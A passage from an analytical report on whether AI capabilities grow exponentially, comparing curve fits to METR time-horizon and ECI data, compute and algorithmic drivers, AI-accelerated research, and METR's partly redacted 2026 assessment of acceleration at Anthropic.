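| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 150 min | 529 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 2 s | 60 s | 0.9 | 11.6 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the 13% miss on the newest model counts more than 500 times as much as the thirtyfold miss on the oldest. A curve fitted this way follows the latest few models and can miss years of earlier growth. Fitting in logarithms gives a factor-of-two error the same weight anywhere in the record.

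Logarithms suit these data better than raw minutes. Ordinary least squares works best when every point has an error of about the same size, and METR's errors are similar when expressed as ratios. The interval for GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes around an estimate of 5.4, roughly a factor of two each way. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as wide in ratio, but more than forty times wider in minutes. Someone who cares only about the next few months might still reasonably give recent models more weight, but squared error in minutes does this by weighting the least certain measurements most heavily.

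### The ceiling and the models that followed

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection. Ge and colleagues don't report their curve's ceiling, but METR's measurements on either side of its 6 June 2025 inflection give a rough estimate. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. Doubling those gives a ceiling of about 190 to 220 minutes, or a little over three hours.

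The single sigmoid failed as a forecast within months. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the sample, and METR measured its horizon at 289 minutes on the old tasks. METR added that result to its public record in December 2025, almost seven weeks before the preprint. The measurement alone didn't refute the sigmoid's ceiling, since its confidence interval extended down to 110 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is much harder to reconcile with that ceiling. The enlarged task set gives some recent models longer horizons, but raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon grew, would still leave it below six hours.

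Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks this first among curves that forecasters expected to flatten too soon. It also cites United Nations projections of falling birth rates and official forecasts of solar power, both of which repeatedly predicted that the trend would level off just after the latest data point. The essay accepts that every exponential must end, but suggests assuming, when nobody understands the process, that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. On one version of that rule, a trend that has lasted a years has an a/(a + b) chance of lasting at least b more. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend is seven years old and has a 7/9 chance, or about 78%, of lasting at least two more years.

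The 22% depends on the choice of starting date and on treating AI as a complete mystery. Even so, it is large enough that the failure of past sigmoid forecasts doesn't guarantee that the next one will fail. The essay also discusses the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine, each with its own S-curve, until nobody had enough reason to build a new generation. Ge and colleagues' more complex model has the same structure.

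### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

In this model, base ability comes from training before the reasoning stage, including more data and larger models. Reasoning then multiplies it:

horizon = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and each γ sets the scale of one part. For models without reasoning, r is zero. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning helps little without a good base model but greatly improves a good one. In their preferred version, b and r each follow a sigmoid in the release date. The base curve's inflection is on 21 November 2024, soon after o1-preview's release, and the reasoning curve's is on 6 June 2026. That is exactly a year after the single sigmoid's inflection, so the two forecasts are easy to confuse.

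Their theorem describes what happens when several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections multiply together. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially, because every component does. Between the first and last inflections it keeps growing, but its growth rate falls as one component after another levels off. After the last inflection it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. With k components whose inflections are α apart, the middle stretch is roughly

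f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

so the growth rate is k − x/α, which declines steadily toward zero. A series of new techniques can therefore look much like one long exponential, and end when the techniques do.

The theorem can't explain a speed-up, though, because each sigmoid bends only downward on a logarithmic axis, and so does their product. The doubling time can therefore only lengthen, but METR's shortened after 2023. The fitted model allows for this because its reasoning part enters as 1 + γ₂r, which has no effect until reasoning models appear and can then raise the growth rate.

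The failure of the three-hour ceiling is little evidence about this version, whose forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Only later models can test the plateau, and even they can't show immediately whether it is real, because a sigmoid keeps rising for some time after its inflection. Ge and colleagues say that a breakthrough as large as reasoning would sustain growth, and that their curves can't predict whether one will come.

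The paper presents the plateau as a plausible alternative and does not rule out continued exponential growth. The version for the ICML machine-learning conference has a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract also disclaims any rigorous forecast and calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts.

Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, avoids the problem with using minutes by modelling ability on a logarithmic scale. It estimates each task's difficulty for AI along with the trend, so two tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty. Four trends fitted the results on the enlarged task set about equally well: a straight line (an exponential in hours), a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. They gave very different dates for reaching a horizon of one working month.

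| Trend in ability | Average date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| Curve with a ceiling | Almost never | – |

The power law could have bent either way, and it bent upward when fitted to the data. A METR researcher replied that a straight line or a slight upward bend would probably fit the full record since 2019 best. With the older models included, the four curves still fit almost equally well, and the data showed a kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

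### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | Formula for capability y at time t |
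|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with at most one break | Straight, or changing slope once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The comparison uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line fitted to it is METR's ordinary exponential, and an exponential fitted to it is a double exponential in hours.

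To imitate a forecaster working through the record, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on all the data from the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process to the end. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI chose the six-month window in advance and prepared the data in four ways, including one that kept a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

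Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. It judged which results were close by removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the record for daily data, and checking whether the ranking changed.

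A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on such conditions. The record also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope is hard to detect.

This is good evidence against a single straight line on three of the measures, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change. Epoch AI chose the split in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to matter. A forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models to draw a second line through. Once a few existed, extending a line fitted only to them worked better than averaging them with older models.

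The contest also provides little evidence about plateaus. Apart from the two options that join or separate straight lines, none of its curves can bend downward. It didn't include Ge and colleagues' sigmoids, so its results can't be used to compare them with the exponential.

### Did the tests create the speed-up of 2024?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change more exactly. The best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models and to more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. April is slightly early for this explanation, since o1-preview did not appear until September. In Epoch's scores, the frontier rose by only about 1.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It rose by 5 points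 in the next six weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model. However, the early scores are uncertain, and the interval for GPT-4 spans 18 points.

Lewis suspects that the tests produced some of this acceleration, partly because newer ones have higher discrimination, the slope α in the ECI's formula. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones on average. Many of them also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. The formula allows for different slopes, but it can't fully correct for a change in what the benchmarks test. If new benchmarks shift the index toward the strengths of new models, those models will appear to have gained more general ability than they have.

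WeirdML, a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination, shows no speed-up, which fits this explanation and Epoch AI's equally well. The two explanations are hard to separate for the ECI because new kinds of benchmarks and models arrived in the same year.

Lewis makes a similar argument about METR's tasks, which come mainly from two sets. SWAA has 66 tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, and HCAST has 97 that take 1 minute to 30 hours. A long task may require many short steps in a row, which magnifies small differences in reliability. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 98% to 99% raises its success rate on 100-step tasks from 13% to 37%. Steady improvement could therefore look slow while models worked through SWAA and fast once they moved on to HCAST. Lewis finds a bend in the raw scores at about 25%, near the transition from SWAA to HCAST.

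Fitting one curve across both sets of tasks is a problem because better results on the short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon would be about 25% lower. The better results would make the fitted curve steeper, so it would cross 50% at a shorter task length.

However, the sets join too early to explain what happened in 2024. Kwa and colleagues report success rates for each set separately.

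| Model | Released | SWAA | HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 98% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 98% | 30% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 100% | 54% |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | 65% |

By March 2023, GPT-4 could complete almost all SWAA tasks, so nearly all later progress had to come from longer tasks. On HCAST alone, the score rose by 7 percentage points in the 14 months to GPT-4o and by 35 points in the next 11 months. This change of pace appears within HCAST, so joining HCAST to SWAA can't have produced it. Some of it could still be an artefact if HCAST contains many tasks of the difficulty that models reached in late 2024, since a small gain in ability would then let models complete many of them at once.

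## What could keep growth exponential, slow it or speed it up?

Fitting a curve to past results gives no reason to expect the trend to continue. Forecasters look for reasons in the computing power developers use for training, the algorithms that turn it into ability, and the research that improves those algorithms.

### Why the index is straight and the horizon exponential

Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability score C to its training compute F, the number of arithmetic operations in its training:

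C = k ln F + b

The slope k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same score with fewer operations. Effective compute, E, is training compute multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms reduce the operations needed. A method that needs only a sixth of the operations for the same result raises effective compute sixfold. Using E, the formula becomes C = k ln E plus a constant.

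Suppose training compute grows by a factor f each year and better algorithms contribute a further factor a. Effective compute E then grows by a factor of fa each year, and C rises linearly, by k ln(fa) per year. The conversion from C to time horizon is h = exp(3.69C − 4.58), so h is proportional to E^(3.69k). Ho and colleagues' central estimate of k is 0.168, which makes the exponent 0.62. The horizon therefore grows exponentially, by a factor of (fa)^0.62 each year.

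For example, if training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. C then rises by 0.53 a year, and the horizon doubles every 128 days. The measured figures are 0.55 a year for the frontier and 131 days for METR's trend since 2023. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sixfold figure for algorithms comes from the same capability scores.

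The trend's slope depends on the logarithm of annual growth in effective compute, so it changes proportionally less than the inputs do. If compute growth falls from 4 times a year to 2.5, effective compute grows 15-fold a year instead of 24-fold. The ratio of ln 15 to ln 24 is 0.85, so the slope falls by about 15% and a 131-day doubling time becomes about 154 days. Growth then stays exponential at the new rate unless the growth rate of the inputs changes again.

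### How fast the inputs are growing

The 2.5 in that example is a real figure for chips, not training runs. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. Leading developers can increase their compute faster than this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. If their share were 40%, and their compute grew 4 times a year while the world's grew 2.6 times, they would be using all of it in a little over two years. By then, their growth would have to slow to the pace of chip production, unless production sped up.

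Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain. Ho and colleagues measured how much extra compute raises scores (k) within three families of Meta's models: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family has a single training recipe, so differences in score within it should come from compute. They then attributed the rest of the frontier's rise to algorithms. The results for LLaMA and LLaMA 2 imply that algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score by factors of 5 and 4 a year. The result for LLaMA 3.1 implies a factor of 20, because extra compute helped its models less, which leaves more of the frontier's progress to attribute to algorithms. The central estimate is 6, and the full range is 1 to 50.

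*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year in 2023–2025, compared with about 3 in Ho and colleagues' earlier study of 2012–2023. MIRI fitted its trend to the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute, and included gains from training after the text-prediction stage. This measures how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute, which may be faster than algorithmic progress at the frontier. A small model that learned from a larger model's output can also appear to have needed less compute than it did, because the larger model's training isn't counted. Ho and colleagues excluded such models.

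The table shows how much the choice matters. Every row starts from a 131-day doubling time with compute growing 4 times a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Share of progress due to algorithms | Doubling time if compute growth falls to 2.5 times | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 44% | 162 days | 296 days |
| 6 times | 56% | 154 days | 232 days |
| 16 times | 67% | 148 days | 197 days |
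| 60 times | 75% | 143 days | 175 days |

Recent evidence from a leading developer favours the lower rows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding that figure, even with no limit on the pace of its research. We can't tell from this upper limit how fast the runs grew. If they hadn't grown at all, better methods would have had to supply the whole factor of 24.

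*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside essay, estimates that perhaps 60% to 80% of progress comes from sources other than larger training runs or spending on data. This also points to the lower half of the table.

### Do algorithms need compute too?

Progress in algorithms probably depends on compute, although the table treats the two as independent. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the search for better algorithms as well as training runs.

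Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build this dependence into a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from the premises that spending on compute drives algorithmic progress and that both compute and time horizons grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They derive that horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. In their model, if compute growth falls from 4x to 2.5x a year, the slope of the horizon trend falls by 34%, and the doubling time rises from 131 days to 198 instead of 154. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would eventually stop growing too.

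The premise of constant growth is doubtful. On METR's enlarged task set, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024, while chip sales grew more slowly after 2023 than during that year. These trends could be reconciled if the leading developers' compute followed a different path from the industry's, or if algorithms respond to compute with a delay. But strict proportionality between compute and progress would not easily explain a change like the arrival of reasoning models, which raised capability quickly without a matching rise in compute.

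The two inputs are also linked because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. It might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that moved from the smaller run to the larger one would record a big algorithmic gain without discovering anything new, and that source of gains would disappear if runs stopped growing. Davidson expects the distortion to be small if companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do, because runs don't grow much in that time.

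### A constant chance of failure

Effective compute gives a rate of growth, but it doesn't explain why better models should manage longer tasks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple mechanism in 2025. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, with hours measured by how long the work takes a person. If λ is the failure rate per hour, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

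success = e^(−λt)

Setting this to one half gives a 50% time horizon of ln 2/λ. At a failure rate λ of 10% an hour, the 50% horizon is 6.9 hours. The 80% horizon is ln(1.25)/λ, or 2.2 hours, and the 99% horizon is 6 minutes. Halving λ doubles all three.

The hours here are a proxy for the number of steps in a task. Later work treats a task as a series of subtasks, each of which the model fails with probability P, so it completes all n subtasks with probability (1 − P)^n. For the horizon to grow exponentially, the failure rate P has to fall by the same factor in each period, so that going from 10% to 5% takes as long as going from 5% to 2.5%. A plausible reason for such a steady fall is that developers have increased their training data exponentially, and a model is less likely to fail at a subtask if it has trained on something similar. If the horizon is proportional to E^0.62, where E is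 effective compute, the failure rate is proportional to E^(−0.62), so halving it takes about three times the effective compute.

The simplest version of this model doesn't quite fit METR's results. It makes the 50% horizon 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every AI, but Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six. The model differs from METR's curve for a ratio of five more on long tasks than on short ones.

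| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12% |

Letting the failure rate differ between tasks removes most of the disagreement. A model might rarely slip on one kind of project and keep slipping on another, and the successes at great lengths would come from the first kind. If the rates across tasks follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, average success is

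success = 1/(1 + t/h)

This is METR's curve with β equal to 1, which makes the 50% horizon exactly four times the 80% horizon. The variation also fits METR's finding that GPT-5 reliably completed some tasks near its horizon and reliably failed others.

If failures that a better model can't remove, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions, occur at 1% an hour, the measured horizon can never exceed 69 hours. But if the failure rate λ falls by a fixed amount each year, the horizon follows a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential. For example, if λ starts at 10% an hour and falls by 2 percentage points every year, the horizon goes from 6.9 hours to 8.7, 11.6, 17.3 and 34.7 in successive years, and becomes infinite in the fifth.

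*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) reports a common reason to expect the trend to bend upward. The planning and error-correction skills that an AI needs for a task of several weeks should also let it complete one of several months. If an agent corrects the mistakes it notices, it fails only because of those it misses. Raising the share it catches from 90% to 95% therefore halves its failure rate, and catching nearly all of them could extend its horizon enormously. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that longer projects mostly demand more of the same skills, and a project of several months may also require kinds of judgement that no shorter task does.

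### Harder ideas and a temporary boost

Algorithmic progress could slow even with plenty of compute, if ideas become harder to find. Suppose each sixfold improvement takes twice as much research as the one before. If research effort doubles every year, algorithms still improve sixfold every year. If effort stops growing, the next sixfold improvement takes two years and the one after that takes four. Exponential progress in algorithms may therefore depend on exponential growth in research effort, which developers have to keep paying for. Rapid growth in revenue and funding at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Epoch AI describes, has made this possible so far.

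Progress could also slow when developers can no longer increase reinforcement learning compute much faster than their total compute budget. In 2024 they used far less compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They could therefore increase it tenfold, and then tenfold again, without greatly increasing the total. Suppose reinforcement learning began at 1% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every six months, while pretraining compute grew fourfold every year. The two would be equal after about 17 months. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only about as fast as the total budget.

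If this is what produced the fast progress of 2024 and 2025, growth should return to its earlier rate, but the gains should remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave horizons about 11 times as long as the old trend predicted, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate. Extrapolating from the fast period would then overestimate every later model by a widening margin.

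Good evidence supports the first half of the argument. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3's was 0.902. Yet from GPT-4o to o1 to o3, scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149. Almost all of that 22-point gain must have come from later training and from giving the models time to reason.

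The second half, that the boost runs out and growth slows, is harder to test because pretraining began improving again. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then advanced from GPT-5.3 onwards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, dates the start of the acceleration to February 2026. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

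So one source of growth may have been fading as another grew, like the successive sigmoids in Ge and colleagues' theorem. METR found no comparable speed-up in OpenAI's capability scores. This could be because better pretraining was replacing slower gains from reinforcement learning, or because loss doesn't convert into capability at a fixed rate.

The boost may also have reached developers at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of comments begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Neither company has had a second such change. Anthropic's may have come from the same reinforcement learning boost, a year later. An industry-wide trend could then appear to speed up twice, because a different company leads it each time.

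### When each doubling comes sooner

AI that does AI research could push the curve the other way. Better models would find better algorithms faster, which would produce better models sooner. A simple formula for this, which the *AI 2027* scenario also used, makes each doubling take a fixed fraction d less time than the last. If the first takes T₀, the second takes T₀(1 − d), the third takes T₀(1 − d)², and so on. The first n doublings together take

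T₀ · (1 − (1 − d)^n)/d

As n grows, (1 − d)^n shrinks toward zero and the total time approaches T₀/d, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes 131 days and d is 10%, that time is 1,310 days, or about 3.6 years. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon.

| Doublings | Horizon reached | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 hours | 262 days | 249 days |
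| 5 | 384 hours | 655 days | 536 days |
| 10 | 12,288 hours | 1,310 days | 853 days |
| 20 | 12.6 million hours | 2,620 days | 1,151 days |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 1,310 days |

The curves are only 13 days apart after two doublings, too little to detect with current measurements, but more than a year apart after ten. A larger d brings forward the date when the curve becomes infinite. At d = 50%, the formula gives the hyperbola from the start of the report, which became infinite after twice the length of the first doubling.

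No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before that date. Whether it ever applies depends on whether the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the amount each improvement requires. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of algorithmic quality doubles the amount it can do in a given time, and each doubling needs m times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes m/2 times as long as the last. That is 10% less time if m is 1.8, the same time if m is 2, and 10% more if m is 2.2. These values of m are invented. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish data to help outsiders assess whether such an explosion will happen.

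Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the labour alone raises progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. If m is still 1.8, the next doubling takes 1.8/1.46, or 1.23, times as long as the last, and the feedback loop slows down. If research compute doubles along with labour, the next doubling takes only 0.9 times as long. Growth in chip supply falls between these two cases. Algorithms that improve sixfold a year double in 4.6 months. Chip sales double every nine months, so they grow by a factor of 1.43 in that time. If research compute grew at the same rate, the next doubling would take about 5% longer than the last. The same AI researchers could therefore produce superexponential,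 exponential or sub-exponential growth, depending on how much compute they had.

Developers could work around a shortage of chips by learning more from each experiment or by running more AI researchers on the hardware they have. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6 times. But if AI does most research tasks and not all of them, people would be the slowest part of the process, which would weaken the feedback. After accounting for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, whereas METR had estimated 80%.

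### How to tell the causes apart

Several of these causes produce the same time-horizon curve for years, so the curve alone can't identify which is at work. Their expected effects on other measurements differ more.

| Cause | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Effective compute, with algorithms independent of chips | A fall in compute growth from 4 times a year to 2.5 lengthens the doubling time only to about 154 days |
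| Compute that also drives algorithms | The same fall lengthens it to about 198 days, and algorithmic progress slows too |
| A constant failure rate, equal across tasks | The 50% horizon stays 3.1 times the 80% horizon as models improve, and success at ten times the horizon is close to zero |
| Error-correction skills that carry over to longer tasks | Time horizons accelerate while the ECI keeps rising in a straight line |
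| Ideas becoming harder to find | Algorithmic progress slows unless research effort keeps growing, even if training runs keep getting larger |
| A temporary boost from reinforcement learning | Growth slows once reinforcement learning takes a large share of training compute, at different dates for different developers |
| AI doing AI research | Doubling times keep shrinking even if training runs stay the same size, first at developers with the strongest internal models |

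Outsiders can check the third and fourth rows with published test results. Checking the others requires figures that companies usually keep secret, such as the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning or the compute they use for experiments. Kaplan acknowledges that labs rarely share even their pretraining losses. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a steady doubling time means that the causes of growth are steady or that a slowdown in one has happened to cancel a speed-up in another.

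## Did progress speed up again in 2025 and 2026?

Progress probably did speed up at Anthropic, by about a factor of two. The evidence for the frontier as a whole is weaker. Most of what outsiders know comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining the kind of figures companies usually keep secret.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, as its main published measure. On this measure, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken roughly two years. OpenAI led an earlier speed-up in 2024, which came with reasoning models.

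More broadly, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and easily graded results. The team would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate depends somewhat on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the apparent speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing them hides some of its progress. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the question using public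 data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

### One jump or a steeper line?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was well ahead of the company's earlier models, but this may not mean that progress has sped up for good. Todd wrote in May that the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. In either case, progress should return to its old pace.

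A single jump and a steeper line can look the same for a while. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts METR's new trend at 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 points a year for the old one. The table compares the steeper line with the old line plus a hypothetical jump of 7 points after six months.

| Months after October 2025 | Points gained on the steeper line | Points gained on the old line with one jump |
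|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 (just after the jump) | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | 22 | 18 |
| 12 | 29 | 22 |

The two accounts match exactly at month six. Telling them apart requires models from well after the jump, preferably from the same large family as the model that produced it. METR had some of these, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. Their scores kept rising faster than the old trend line predicted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models.

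The extra models don't rule out a mixture of a one-off jump and a faster trend. Rodriguez describes an objection from Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate for long tasks. Ord treats Mythos as a one-off gain from a bigger training run, and the remaining points then show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. According to dprkay, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

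The graph also has fewer independent points than it appears to have. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress on the new trend. dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same underlying models. If so, the evidence for a lasting change of slope depends heavily on the last few points.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and were not the main reason for its conclusion.

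The doubling of Anthropic's slope that nostalgebraist observed is visible in the ordinary, public ECI, although some commentators think the change is visible only in the internal models. It may also not be a new kind of change, because OpenAI's slope doubled in a similar way and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused that.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and calls the figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

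The simplest alternative explanation is more training compute. METR had Anthropic's compute figures for many kinds of training, and is confident that the speed-up didn't come from compute growing faster than before. A month later, Kaplan attributed most recent progress to algorithms, which is consistent with METR's conclusion. But this doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company that uses its compute unevenly, with one very large run followed by several modest ones, can see its scores jump even if its average growth in compute hasn't changed.

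It also leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. Because that compute grew, Tadepalli attributed less than half of the speed-up to AI. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites a similar finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the speed-up to higher spending and other inputs and leave open how much AI contributed.

The published argument for 80% rests mostly on when the speedup began and how long it has lasted. The faster trend began in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doesn't think any of them can explain why it has lasted. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the estimate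 for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Anthropic redacted the rest of the reasoning. It was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster.

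As a result, outsiders can redraw the AECI graph and argue about its slope, as dprkay and Ord did, but they can't redo the 80% estimate. They also can't check METR's finding that no shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas looks likely to stop progress within twelve months. METR isn't confident of that finding, which changed several times as more information came in, and people who saw everything disagreed about it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

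Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the pace of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, provided that AI could plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed. In August it reported a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the same report. On 10 November Anthropic went further than METR and told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

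Relying on expectations is reasonable, because faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has produced a model. But in the filing, Anthropic doesn't say which models it means, how much of a speedup it expects or when, and its redactions from METR's assessment include forecasts for future models. McCandlish promised in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

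### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

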